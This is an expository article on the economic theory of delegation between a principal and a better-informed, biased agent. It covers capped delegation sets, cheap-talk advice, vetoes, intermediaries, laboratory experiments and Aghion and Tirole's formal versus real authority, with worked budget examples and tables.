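# The theory of delegation and authority: when to let a better-informed agent decide

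## Describing the decision and limiting the agent's choices

In economics, the theory of delegation is about who should make a decision when the person entitled to make it knows less than someone else. The principal is the person with the right to decide, and the agent is the better-informed party who advises her or decides for her. (By convention, the principal is "she" and the agent is "he".) Shareholders and a chief executive have this relationship, as do a legislature and the agency that writes its detailed rules. The state is the fact that the agent knows and the principal does not, such as the demand in a new market or a firm's true costs.

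If a principal and her better-informed agent had the same aims, she could simply let him decide. But agents usually want something slightly different. An agent's bias is the difference between the decision he wants and the one the principal would want if she knew what he knows. The standard example is a manager who likes running a large division and so wants to invest more than the owners would. If the owners let him decide, the investment will reflect both his knowledge and his preference for a larger division.

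An owner could remove the manager's bias by charging him for each extra unit of investment, with the charge set to exactly offset his liking for size. Delegation theory assumes that she cannot use such payments. *Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025) treats their absence as a defining feature of the problem and lists tariff caps and fiscal rules among its applications. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2019) notes that the law often forbids payments between a regulator and a monopolist.

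Bengt Holmström gave the problem its modern form in his 1977 doctoral thesis and a 1984 book chapter, *On the Theory of Delegation*. Suppose the principal promises to act on the agent's reports by a fixed rule. The agent will send whichever report produces the decision he likes best, whether or not it is true. The principal might as well list the decisions that some report would produce and let the agent pick one. This list is called the delegation set. It may hold a single decision, in which case the principal has in effect decided alone, or every decision, which is full delegation. If it holds everything between a lower and an upper limit, economists call it interval delegation.

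The theory assumes commitment, meaning that the principal can bind herself not to overrule the agent. Once the agent has chosen, she can often infer the state from his choice, and she would then like to overrule him. Without commitment, the agent would expect this and choose differently from the start, and his choice would only be advice.

### A head office and a division's budget

A head office must set a division's budget on a scale from 0 to 1. The right budget, θ, is equally likely to lie anywhere on that scale. Only the division head knows θ, and he wants a budget of θ + b, where b is a constant. Head office measures its loss as the squared distance between the actual budget and θ, averaged over all values of θ. The division head measures his loss the same way, but from θ + b.

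If head office decides alone, its best choice is the midpoint, 0.5, and its loss is the variance of a uniform variable, 1/12 or about 0.083. If it delegates fully, every budget is b too high and the loss is b². Full delegation is therefore better when b is below 0.289. Even if the division head overshoots by a quarter of the whole scale, head office does better to delegate fully than to decide alone.

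Head office can improve on both with a cap, c. Under the cap, the division head chooses θ + b in states up to c − b, and c in every higher state. A floor would not help, because he already asks for too much in every state and a floor could only push his requests up.

Raising the cap slightly changes nothing in states below c − b, where the agent already gets what he wants. It changes the budget only in the states above, so head office should choose c for those states alone. With squared losses, the best single decision for a group of states is their average, so the cap must equal the principal's best guess of the state, given that the cap binds. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives the same condition for a wider family of distributions. Here the states from c − b to 1 average (1 + c − b)/2, and setting that equal to c gives c = 1 − b. The cap therefore starts to bind at θ = 1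 − 2b.

The loss has two parts. In the states below 1 − 2b the budget is b too high, which contributes b²(1 − 2b). The remaining states run from b below the cap to b above it, and their squared errors add up to 2b³/3. Together:

loss = b² − 2b³ + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3

The expected loss under the cap rises with b and reaches 1/12, the loss from deciding alone, at b = 1/2. Capped delegation therefore beats deciding alone for every bias below 1/2. At b = 1/2 the cap is 0.5 and the division head chooses it in every state, so he has no discretion left.

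| Bias b | Best cap | Loss, deciding alone | Loss, full delegation | Loss, best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

At a bias of 0.1, the cap adds little, because nearly all of the gain comes from letting the division head decide at all. At 0.3, the cap matters a great deal. A head office that compared only full delegation with its own guess would find full delegation worse and keep the decision, and its loss would be about 50% larger than with the cap.

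When the state is uniformly distributed, leaving a gap in the middle of the permitted range only increases the average loss. If the gap is 2g wide, a division head whose favourite budget falls inside it moves to the nearer edge, which is below his favourite in half of those states and above it in the other half. He still overshoots by b on average, but his choices are more scattered, so the average loss in those states rises from b² to b² + g²/3.

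Later papers differ on how much of this Holmström proved. Ball and Gao credit him with showing that an interval is optimal in this uniform case. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, write that he proved a best set exists but looked only at intervals. They say Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano first solved the uniform case without that restriction, in 1991.

### Other distributions and a bias that varies

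The uniform distribution and the constant bias are simplifying assumptions. *Optimal delegation* (Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek, 2008) lets the state follow a general distribution and the bias change with the state, but keeps quadratic losses.

Suppose the principal learned only that the state is θ or lower. She would choose the average of her ideal decisions over those states. The effective backward bias, T(θ), is the agent's ideal decision at θ minus that choice, multiplied by the probability that the state is θ or lower. The effective forward bias, S(θ), is the mirror image: the agent's ideal decision at θ minus what the principal would choose knowing only that the state is θ or higher, multiplied by the probability of that. In symbols, with F for the cumulative distribution of the state, y_A for the agent's ideal decision and y_P for the principal's:

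T(θ) = F(θ) × (y_A(θ) − average of y_P over states up to θ)

S(θ) = (1 − F(θ)) × (y_A(θ) − average of y_P over states from θ up)

In the budget example, S(θ) = (1 − θ)(b − (1 − θ)/2). This is zero at θ = 1 − 2b, where the best cap starts to bind. The two points coincide because a forward bias of zero means that the agent's favourite decision at θ is also the principal's best single decision for all the states above θ.

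T and S also determine whether delegation has any value. It does if, at some state, T is positive and S is negative, meaning that the agent's ideal there lies above what the principal would choose for the lower states and below what she would choose for the higher ones. A menu of two decisions, with the agent switching between them at that state, is then better for the principal than deciding alone, and the best such menu reduces the loss by 4 × T × (−S). With b = 0.3, head office could offer budgets of 0.34 and 0.66. The division head would switch at θ = 0.2, and the loss would fall from 0.083 to 0.058, not far above the 0.054 under the best cap. In the example, S is negative at some state only when b is below 1/2, which agrees with the earlier result.

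Whether the best set is an interval depends on the curvature of T. *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022), which applies the result to rules on workplace safety, restates it as follows: if T is strictly convex, the best set is an interval or a single decision. With a constant bias b, a small hole in the range moves some choices down and others up, and it can help only if the states in which it moves them down are much more likely. The density of the state would have to fall at a proportional rate faster than 1/b. With a bias of 0.1, that is a steep fall of almost two thirds over every tenth of the scale. So when the bias is small, intervals are safe for most ordinary distributions. The 2004 paper works through an exponential distribution cut off at 1, whose density falls at the constant rate 1/β. A cap is best if b is below β, but if b is above β the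 principal should decide without the agent.

Alonso and Matouschek also apply their results to a regulator facing a monopolist who knows his own costs. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk note that this application leaves out the firm's option to close, so the optimal policy sometimes has the monopolist running at a loss. If the firm can close, a price cap is still best under linear demand and a single-peaked cost distribution, but the regulator has to set it higher.

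### Where an interval is the wrong answer

So far the agent has wanted too much, by a similar amount in every state, but an agent may instead be too cautious. Suppose the right budget is uniform as before, but the division head's favourite moves only a fifth as fast, from 0.4 when θ is 0 to 0.6 when θ is 1. He and head office agree on average. No interval does better than full delegation, which leaves a loss of 0.053 because he barely responds to what he knows. If head office instead permits only the budgets 0.25 and 0.75, he takes the lower one when θ is below a half and the higher one otherwise, and the loss drops to 0.021. Melumad and Shibano found that two options are optimal when the bias is sensitive enough to the state. In this example, they beat the best interval once the agent's favourite moves less than half as fast as the principal's. Hu and Lei (2022) observe in *The optimality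 of (stochastic) veto delegation* that when the agent wants the same thing in every state, his choice from an interval reveals no information.

Removing the middle can also help by encouraging the agent to learn the state when doing so takes effort, a case Ball and Gao study. Suppose again that the bias is a constant 0.1 and the cap is 0.9. A division head who has learned nothing expects the right budget to be 0.5 and so takes 0.6, which the cap permits. If head office forbids everything strictly between 0.5 and 0.7, his expected loss from staying ignorant rises by 0.01, because both of the nearest permitted budgets are 0.1 away from the one he wants. If he knows the state, his average loss rises by only 0.0007, since the gap affects him only when θ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. His gain from learning the state therefore rises from 0.081 to 0.090. Head office also loses 0.0007 on average when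 he is informed. If he stays ignorant and chooses 0.5, head office gets the budget it would have set itself.

This leads to the paper's oddest result, that for a range of effort costs the principal prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one. An unbiased agent who knows nothing wants 0.5, just as she does, so she cannot punish his ignorance without hurting herself. The hole helps when the bias is small, but when the bias is large enough and effort responds to incentives in the right way, the plain interval is best again.

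*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) keeps Holmström's assumptions but allows only finitely many equally likely states, and finds that an agent with a smaller bias does not always get more freedom. In the simplest case, the right budget is either 0 or 1. If head office permits only those two budgets, a division head with a bias of 0.1 picks correctly in both states, and so does one with a bias of 0.4, so both get the same menu. At a bias of 0.6 the best menu becomes 0.1 and 1.1, and at 0.7 it becomes 0.2 and 1.2. Both budgets rise, but the division head still has two to choose from. The higher budget is set too large for either state because, at 1, the division head would choose it even when the right budget is 0.

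Anesi and Seidmann show that this is typical. The principal still does better with a less biased agent, but a small change in bias usually doesn't change the number of options. She removes one only at certain critical values. The options she has to rule out are compromises. They illustrate this with American judges, who instruct juries not to convict on a lesser charge merely because the evidence for the serious one is unclear. As the number of states grows, the best menu converges to Holmström's interval, so the two models do not conflict, but the result that a more aligned agent gets more discretion depends on having a continuum of states.

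All these results assume that the principal knows how likely each state is, but a firm entering a new market may have no idea. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that she judges each rule by its loss in the worst possible state. If she uses a fixed delegation set, she can do no better than delegate fully when b is at most 1/2 and otherwise fix the budget at 0.5, because any flexible set exposes her to the full bias in some state. She can do better by drawing the set at random. Suppose that, at b = 1/2, she fixes the budget at 0.25 with probability one third and otherwise permits anything from 0.5 to 1. Her worst-case loss falls from 0.25 to 0.19, because the two sets produce their largest losses in different states. The best rule always permits a default budget, forbids a range just above it, and permits an interval beyond that range, with limits drawn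 at random. This reduces the worst-case loss to 0.17. Few head offices will set budgets at random, but the rest of the rule resembles the familiar practice of giving an agent a routine budget and allowing a much larger one only for a strong case.

Principals rarely delegate one decision at a time. Kleiner (2022), in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, considers two decisions with independent uniform states and the same bias in each. Once the bias reaches 1/2, neither decision is worth delegating separately, but delegating them with linked limits is worthwhile however large the bias. For example, under a joint limit on two budgets, the division head must accept a smaller budget for one division to get a larger one for the other, so his choice reveals which division needs the money more.

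### When only the relationship backs the promise

The cap works because head office keeps its word. When the division head asks for 0.5 and his bias is 0.1, head office can infer that the right budget is 0.4 and would prefer to grant that amount. Inside a firm, there is often no court to stop it. Alonso and Matouschek describe delegated rights as "loaned, not owned", a phrase they take from George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy.

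*Relational Delegation* examines how far repeated interaction can replace a binding promise. A long-lived principal meets a new agent each period, the state becomes public at the end of the period, and everyone knows what happened in earlier periods. If she overrules an agent she had promised to follow, later agents stop trusting her promises, and from then on she has only the advice they give without that trust. She keeps her promise if the gain from breaking it once is no larger than the discounted value of the trust she would lose.

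Under the best cap, the principal's gain from breaking her promise is never more than b², the benefit of removing the bias from one decision. A principal who can just resist a correction of size b therefore delegates exactly as she would under a binding contract, and further trust makes no difference. In the budget example with b = 0.3, breaking the promise gains her 0.09 once, but her expected loss rises from 0.054 to 0.083 in every later period, because the agent's advice is uninformative at so large a bias. She keeps the promise only if she values the next period at 75 per cent of the present one or more. The promise is easier to keep when the bias is smaller, and at b = 0.1 the threshold is about 31 per cent.

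A less patient principal has to give up the cap. Agents know she would overrule them if they revealed the exact state. Her best course is to offer a short menu of separate decisions instead. She then learns only roughly where the state lies from the agent's pick, and the less precisely she knows it, the less she can gain by interfering. Alonso and Matouschek's example is a dean who lets a department make either two junior offers or one senior offer, and no other combination, even in a year when the junior candidates are unusually good.

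## Asking for advice or handing over the decision

A principal who cannot make even the dean's kind of promise can still ask the agent what he knows and then do as she likes. Economists call this cheap talk, meaning advice that nobody can verify and that has no direct effect on either side's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a biased agent's advice is then always vague, because he can credibly say only which of a few ranges the state lies in.

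Suppose the division head in the budget example has a bias of 0.1 and reports an exact figure. If head office believed him, he would add 0.1 to the right budget. If head office subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, he would add 0.2, and so on. A coarse report avoids the problem because he can exaggerate only by claiming the next range up, which may bring him far more than he wants.

Suppose the division head can say only "low" or "high", with the split at 0.3. Head office then sets the budget at the average of the range he names, which is 0.15 or 0.65. If the right budget is exactly 0.3, he wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so he doesn't mind which he gets. Below 0.3 he prefers the smaller budget and above it the larger one, so he tells the truth. A split at 0.5 would fail because the budgets would be 0.25 and 0.75. If he needed 0.45, he would want 0.55, which is closer to 0.75,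 so he would say "high" when the truth was "low".

With two messages, head office's loss is the variance within each range, weighted by how likely the range is, which comes to (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. Head office sets the budget at the average of the range reported, so the budget is right on average and the division head gains nothing by exaggerating. His loss is 0.041, but it would be zero if he could decide.

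In general, each range has to be 4b wider than the one below it. Two ranges fit on the scale only if b is below 1/4, and three only if it is below 1/12. Even at a bias of 0.01 there are just seven. From 1/4 upwards, head office learns nothing. (There is also always an equilibrium in which head office ignores the division head and he has no reason to say anything useful. The figures here assume that they reach the most informative one.)

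### Why delegation usually beats advice

| Bias b | Loss, deciding alone | Loss, advice | Loss, full delegation | Loss, best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

At a bias of 0.1, head office's loss is three times as large when it asks for advice as when it lets the division head do what he wants. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that the principal should delegate rather than ask for advice unless the conflict of interest is large relative to her uncertainty.

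With N ranges, the loss from advice in the budget example is

loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

If N is 2 or more, the second term alone is at least b², which is the whole loss from full delegation. So full delegation is better whenever advice conveys anything. When b is small, the largest possible N² is about 1/(2b), so each term is about b/6 and the total is about b/3. Halving a small bias therefore halves the loss from advice but cuts the loss from delegation to a quarter. At b = 0.01, the loss from advice is about 33 times the loss from delegation.

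Advice is worthless once the bias reaches 0.25, but full delegation still beats deciding alone until the bias reaches 0.289. The bias is measured as a share of the range of possible budgets. A division head who wants 300,000 more than the right budget should not set the budget himself if the right figure could be anywhere between zero and one million, but he should if the range is zero to two million.

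The best cap does better than any of these, but it requires a principal who can specify in advance which decisions she will allow. Dessein assumes that she can't write the decision into a contract. Liang (2013) notes in *Optimal Delegation via a Strategic Intermediary* that this makes delegation all or nothing, so the relevant comparison is between advice and unlimited delegation.

### Keeping a veto

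As a compromise, the principal can let the agent propose a decision but keep the right to refuse it. Dessein found that this usually makes her worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Even an optional veto can hurt her because she will use it, and the agent changes his proposals because he expects her to.

Suppose the bias is 0.1 and a refusal leaves the division with no budget. If head office approved requests for 0.3, every division that preferred 0.3 to nothing and didn't want more would request it. The right budgets for those divisions lie between 0.05 and 0.2 and average 0.125, which is closer to zero than to 0.3, so head office would refuse.

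The smallest request it can approve is 0.4. In the resulting equilibrium, divisions that need less than 0.1 get nothing, and those that need between 0.1 and 0.3 all ask for 0.4. The outcome matches full delegation only for divisions that need more than 0.3. The loss is 0.016, which is lower than the 0.031 from advice but well above the 0.010 from full delegation.

Whether a veto beats full delegation depends heavily on the default, the decision that takes effect after a refusal. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) restates Dessein's threshold for the uniform case, in which full delegation beats the veto as long as the bias b is at most (1 − default)/3. With a default of zero, the veto helps only when the bias exceeds 1/3, and at that level head office would rather decide alone than delegate fully. With a default of 0.5, the threshold falls to 1/6.

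If the principal can choose the default, a veto can do as well as the best delegation set. In the example, head office should set the default at 1 − b, or 0.9. When the division head needs 0.4 and asks for 0.5, head office would still rather grant 0.4, but its only alternative is 0.9, so it approves. If he asks for more than 0.9, it refuses and he gets 0.9. The outcome is the same as under the best cap, and head office never has to approve a request it would rather refuse.

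The arrangement looks strange, because most refusals would give the division more than it asked for. It also requires head office to bind itself to apply the default after any refusal. Mylovanov shows that if head office could also choose some lower budget that the division head might propose, it would use that budget to correct his bias, and he would stop proposing what he wants.

Legislatures sometimes fix defaults in this way. Mylovanov cites an American appropriations act for 2006 that set aside $340 million for a system to track foreign visitors but withheld $160 million until congressional committees approved a spending plan. Without approval, the department had only the remaining $180 million.

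Mylovanov's equivalence fails for some delegation sets if the agent is cautious, wanting more than the principal in low states and less in high ones. A veto also tends to allow several equilibria, so the parties need some shared understanding of which requests the principal will approve.

*Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (Marino 2007) disputes Dessein's conclusion with a model in which a veto can be better than delegation even when the bias is small. In this model, the prospect of refusal deters the agent from proposing certain poor projects. Mylovanov attributes the disagreement to the default, which seems right because a veto's usefulness depends mostly on what happens after a refusal.

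### Letting someone in between decide

Dessein also found cases in which the principal should give the decision to an intermediary who knows no more than she does but whose preferences are closer to the agent's. He explains in his 2000 working paper, which has the same title as the article, that an intermediary limits the principal's loss of control but still hears enough from the agent.

The budget example shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose a regional manager's bias is smaller than the division head's bias, b, by a small amount d. If the regional manager decides instead of the division head, the loss from biased decisions falls from b² to (b − d)², or by about 2bd. But the division head now only advises, and his advice is vague because his preferences differ from the regional manager's by d. This vagueness adds a loss of about d/3, so letting the regional manager decide is better if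 b is above 1/6.

At b = 0.3, the best regional manager has a bias of 0.15. The division head can credibly tell this manager whether the right budget is above or below 0.2, although he could credibly tell head office nothing. The regional manager sets the budget at 0.25 if the report is "below" and 0.75 if it is "above". Head office's loss is then 0.066, which is lower than the 0.083 from deciding alone or the 0.090 from full delegation, but higher than the 0.054 under the best cap.

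Dessein's main result also applies to the regional manager, who is now a principal with a better-informed agent and would rather delegate than listen. The regional manager's loss is 0.0225 if the division head decides and 0.043 if the regional manager acts on the division head's advice. So the regional manager delegates the decision, and head office's loss is again 0.090. Liang concludes that an intermediary who is free to delegate would never choose to rely on advice. Dessein's intermediary is therefore useful only if the decision cannot be delegated further.

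Liang shows that passing the decision down through a regional manager does no harm if head office can limit what the manager may permit and the manager's bias lies between head office's and the division head's. Head office can then still get the cap it considers best. A regional manager whose bias is opposite to the division head's is harder to deal with. If the division head's bias is 0.1 and the regional manager's is −0.1, the regional manager would cap the budget at 0.7, but head office wants a cap of 0.9. Head office should then forbid some moderate budgets so that the regional manager cannot set the cap at 0.7.

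A principal who keeps the decision can benefit from an intermediary whose bias is opposite to the agent's. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, Liang considers a minister who can reach an informed junior official only through a senior one. If the senior's bias is opposite to the junior's, the senior blurs the junior's messages before passing them on, so the junior gains less by exaggerating and can reveal more. Delegation works less well in this hierarchy because the senior restricts what the junior may do. For some combinations of biases, the minister does better to ask for advice than to delegate.

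### Where advice does as well or better

Dessein's result relies on a decision that can take any value on a scale. Many decisions are instead yes or no, such as whether a bank grants a loan or an editor accepts a paper. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, found that in such cases advice and delegation lead to the same outcome, as long as the bias is small.

Suppose that 40 per cent of projects are good. A good project is worth 1 to the principal and a bad one is worth −1, so without advice she rejects everything and gets nothing. The agent sees a signal between 0 and 1 that tends to be higher for good projects. He gets the same payoff as she does, plus 0.5 whenever she accepts a good project. Under the signal distribution in Garfagnini and colleagues' examples, she would want to accept when the signal is above 0.6, but he wants her to accept when it is above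 0.5.

If he recommends every project with a signal above 0.5, two thirds of his recommendations are good. She knows they include some projects she would have rejected, but she can't tell which, and accepting them all is better than rejecting them all. She gets 0.15 on average, the same as if she let him decide and slightly less than the 0.16 she could get if she saw his signal herself. She would keep following his advice until his extra gain from a good project exceeded 5, which is five times what a good project is worth to her.

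In the budget example, head office responds to exaggeration by setting a lower budget, which makes precise advice impossible. A principal who can only accept or reject a project cannot make a partial adjustment like this. If the agent's bias is so large that she ignores the recommendation, keeping the decision is strictly better, because the agent would accept too many bad projects.

Advice does better still if the principal has some information of her own. Garfagnini and colleagues compare it with a form of delegation in which she looks at her own signal first and hands over the decision only when that signal is inconclusive. If the agent can say only "accept" or "reject", the two arrangements are equally good. But if he can also indicate how strong his evidence is, she can weigh it against hers, and advice is better. Advice is also better than a rule under which both must vote to accept,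 because the agent can be less careful when his vote to accept counts only if she agrees.

The comparison between asking for advice and handing over the decision can also change when the agent has yet to choose what to learn. Information that serves his own aims is more useful to him, but it makes his advice more biased, so a principal who keeps the decision gives that advice less weight. These two effects can cancel exactly, in which case the agent is content to learn what is equally useful to both of them and has no reason to misreport it. Handing him the decision would remove this penalty for serving his own aims.

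Dessein's main result assumes that the principal knows the agent's bias. Often she doesn't, because the bias depends on facts that only the agent has seen. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) explain in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* that advice may then become more informative, and either asking for advice or delegating can be better for her.

### What people do in the laboratory

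Economists have tested these predictions on volunteers who play principal and agent for money. In one game run by Lai and Lim (2012), honest advice was easy because the two disagreed only about the agent's favourite option, which was the worst for the principal. In another, the agent had a reason to make the same claim in every state, so in theory the advice would be worthless and the principal should delegate. Dominguez Martinez and Sloof report in *Communication versus (Restricted) Delegation* (2016) that most behaviour fitted the predictions, but that a substantial fraction of principals in the second game still kept the decision. They also point out that a principal in the first game who could have forbidden the agent's favourite option would not have needed advice.

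The 2026 paper extends an earlier experiment by the same researchers. The experiment involved 466 people at the University of Amsterdam. A manager has to choose one of three projects, A, B or C, and only the worker knows which of four states applies. In three of the states, both want the same project. In the fourth, A pays the manager 120 points and the worker 10, C pays the manager 10 and the worker 120, and B pays each of them 80. The manager can listen to the worker and then choose, or let him choose from the projects she permits.

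The researchers tested three probabilities that the manager's and worker's interests agree. At 60 per cent, a manager who delegates should permit only A and B, which gives her 70 points on average, compared with 60 if she permits all three options. Advice could give her about 75, but only if both players randomise. When interests conflict, the worker sometimes pretends that B is best for both and sometimes that C is. The manager sometimes chooses A when she hears that C is best, which punishes the lie. If the players do not randomise, advice is no better than delegating with the best set of permitted options at any of the three probabilities, and it is worse at 75 per cent.

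| Probability that interests agree | 75% | 60% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects permitted when managers had to delegate (average, out of 3) | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Conflicts in which the worker was open about the conflict or gave no information | 2% | 7% | 12% |
| Managers keeping the decision, with restrictions available | 63% | 65% | 71% |
| Managers keeping the decision, with only full delegation available | not tested | 85% | 94% |

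Managers restricted workers more when conflict was more likely, as the theory predicts. They had good reason to, because workers in the conflict state who could choose any of the three projects took C at least three quarters of the time, even though it left the manager with only 10 points.

Advice was more informative than the theory predicts. Workers mostly told the truth when their interests agreed with the manager's and lied when they did not. At 40 per cent, messages should carry no information, yet the association between the state and the message was 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof found that managers earned significantly more with advice than with delegation only at 60 per cent. At 40 per cent, managers would have earned more by choosing A every time than they did under either arrangement, even though the messages were informative.

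Most managers kept the decision at every level of conflict. This shows that people are reluctant to delegate even where theory gives them little reason to prefer advice, but it doesn't contradict Dessein's model, in which the agent has the same known bias in every state. Experience explains part of this reluctance, since managers who had earned more from delegation in the earlier rounds were more likely to choose it later.

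The researchers have changed their minds about why the advice was so informative. In 2016, they found no sign that honest workers or gullible managers were responsible. The 2026 paper gives a modest role to managers who take messages at face value. Even a few such managers give a calculating worker a reason to report accurately when his interests match the manager's, because a manager who believes him will choose the project they both want.

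## Deciding how closely to check: formal and real authority

In most of the models so far, the agent already knows the state. In practice he often has to find it out, and he will put less effort into this if he expects the principal to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole (1997) model this problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Different people often hold the two. A company's top executives, for example, have formal authority over its divisions but often approve whatever the divisions propose.

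### The model

A principal and an agent can carry out at most one of three or more projects, which all look the same at first. Each would bring the principal a profit and the agent a private benefit, such as experience or better career prospects. Some projects are so bad that both would rather do nothing than pick a project at random.

The principal's best project is worth B to her, and the agent's best project is worth A to him. Congruence measures how far their interests agree. If they carry out the agent's favourite, the principal expects a share α of B, and if they carry out hers, the agent expects a share β of A. In the simplest case, each party gains from only one project, and congruence is the probability that it is the same project for both.

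Both parties then search. The principal learns the payoffs of all the projects with probability E and the agent with probability e; otherwise, each learns nothing. Searching costs the principal g_P(E) and the agent g_A(e), and each further increase in the probability costs more than the last. Afterwards, the party without formal authority suggests a project and the other chooses. The agent earns a fixed wage.

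Suppose the principal keeps formal authority. If her search succeeds, she chooses her own favourite. If only the agent's search succeeds, he proposes his favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. That is better than doing nothing or picking blindly, so she approves it without knowing whether it is the best project. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and it gives the agent real authority. Her approval depends on the assumption that his favourite does her no harm on average. If some of his possible favourites would cost her money, she would want proof that his proposal was not one of them.

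If the principal keeps authority, the payoffs are:

principal: E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB − g_P(E)

agent: E × βA + (1 − E) × e × A − g_A(e)

If she delegates, the agent chooses his favourite whenever he knows it, and follows her suggestion only when his own search has failed:

principal: e × αB + (1 − e) × E × B − g_P(E)

agent: e × A + (1 − e) × E × βA − g_A(e)

Each party searches harder until a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in. With g′ for the cost of that last bit of effort, the conditions are:

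| | Principal's effort | Agent's effort |
|---|---|---|
| Principal keeps authority | (1 − αe)B = g_P′(E) | (1 − E)A = g_A′(e) |
| Principal delegates | (1 − e)B = g_P′(E) | (1 − βE)A = g_A′(e) |

When the principal keeps authority, the agent's work matters only if her own search fails, so the harder she searches, the less he does. Delegation increases his effort, which economists call initiative, because she can no longer overrule him. But she must then accept the option he prefers, even when she knows of a better one.

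### When delegation pays

Suppose both stakes are 1, the principal's search costs E², the agent's costs 0.625e², and congruence is 0.8 on both sides. If the principal keeps authority, the conditions become E = (1 − 0.8e)/2 and e = 0.8(1 − E), which give E = 0.26 and e = 0.59.

| Congruence | Who decides | Principal's effort E | Agent's effort e | Principal's payoff | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
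| 0.8 | Principal | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.541 | 0.428 |
| 0.8 | Agent | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.586 | 0.429 |
| 0.5 | Principal | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.391 | 0.344 |
| 0.5 | Agent | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.391 | 0.414 |
| 0.3 | Principal | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.323 | 0.259 |
| 0.3 | Agent | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.245 | 0.407 |

The principal should delegate when congruence is 0.8 and keep the decision when it is 0.3. At 0.5, the choice makes no difference to her. Delegation increases the agent's effort most at 0.3, but seven in ten of his favourite projects are then worthless to her.

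The principal's existing knowledge also matters. Suppose that experience alone gives her a 60 per cent chance of knowing the best project, and that congruence is 0.5. An informed agent with authority would bring her 0.5 on average, while an uninformed one would take her suggestion and bring her 0.6, so the agent's initiative would make her worse off. Aghion and Tirole therefore expect firms to keep control of the activities they know best.

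They also give a reason to delegate that is unrelated to effort. An agent will accept a lower wage, or less say over other decisions, in return for the right to make decisions he cares about. The principal should therefore let him make the decisions that matter little to her and a lot to him, such as how he dresses.

### Why more checking can make things worse

In this model the principal would like to check less than she does. If she could promise never to search when congruence is 0.8, the agent would raise his effort to 0.8 and she would get 0.64, which is more than she gets from delegating. But the promise isn't credible, because once the agent has done his work she gains by searching for something better.

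Aghion and Tirole contrast this with models of monitoring, in which both sides know in advance what the agent must not do, such as cheat on taxes or embezzle. More checking then makes the agent behave better because it raises the chance of catching him. In their own model, nobody knows at the outset which project is right, and the principal's checking makes the agent's work matter less to the result. A principal can therefore judge whether closer checking will help by asking whether she could have listed the wrong choices beforehand.

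Many jobs contain both kinds of decision. An owner can audit a division's expenses as closely as she likes without discouraging its head from looking for new products. But if she also searches for products herself and overrides his proposals, he will put less effort into looking.

Close checking can also make the agent less willing to share information. Suppose he has information that would make the principal's search easier. If her search succeeds he expects βA, and if it fails he expects eA from his own proposal, so he helps her only if β is larger than e. In the example, he helps at a congruence of 0.8 and withholds the information at 0.3. An agent with formal authority always gains from helping her, since he can use her suggestion if his own search fails and ignore it otherwise.

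### How an agent gains real authority without a formal transfer

A principal who keeps the right to decide can still leave most decisions to the agent, for example because she is overloaded. If her cost of searching doubles in the example, her payoff at a congruence of 0.8 rises from 0.541 to 0.594, because she checks less and the agent does more, but at a congruence of 0.3 it falls from 0.323 to 0.273.

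Aghion and Tirole conclude that a superior should have more subordinates than she can comfortably supervise. At the best number, adding another would reduce profit if everyone's effort stayed the same. They note that she could also check less by spending her time on something else, such as golf, but her subordinates would have no reason to believe she would keep doing so. Dividing the profits among several owners can also reduce checking, because each owner leaves it to the others.

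Urgency also favours approving the agent's proposal without checking it. Suppose the principal starts checking only after the agent has made a proposal, and each month of delay costs a month's profit. If she has a 10 per cent chance per month of finding the best project, checking is worthwhile at a congruence of 0.5 only if the product will sell for more than ten months. At a congruence of 0.8, it has to sell for more than 40 months; otherwise she should approve the proposal at once.

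A principal who deals with many agents can also build a reputation for overruling them only when a project would do real damage. Unlike a principal who rubber-stamps, she knows she would prefer another project but lets the agent's go ahead anyway. She gives up some profit now so that later agents will keep working.

Better measurement of performance can lead the principal to check less closely, because it lets her pay the agent a bonus when her profit is high. The bonus makes him search harder, and she has less to gain from searching because she keeps less of the profit. In the example with a congruence of 0.8, if he values money as much as his private benefit, a bonus of 0.1 raises his effort from 0.59 to 0.69 and lowers hers from 0.26 to 0.20. It also lowers her payoff slightly, to 0.537, so she would not offer it here. Aghion and Tirole use this effect to explain why General Electric's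 head office in the 1980s left its mature businesses alone, apart from strict budgets and bonuses, but was closely involved in aerospace and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure.

### Keeping the right to stop a project later

Under what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the agent can start a project without approval, but the principal can stop it later at some loss to herself. She stops it only if enough is at stake and she finds out that the project is wrong. Their examples include the impeachment of a president and the takeover of a badly run company.

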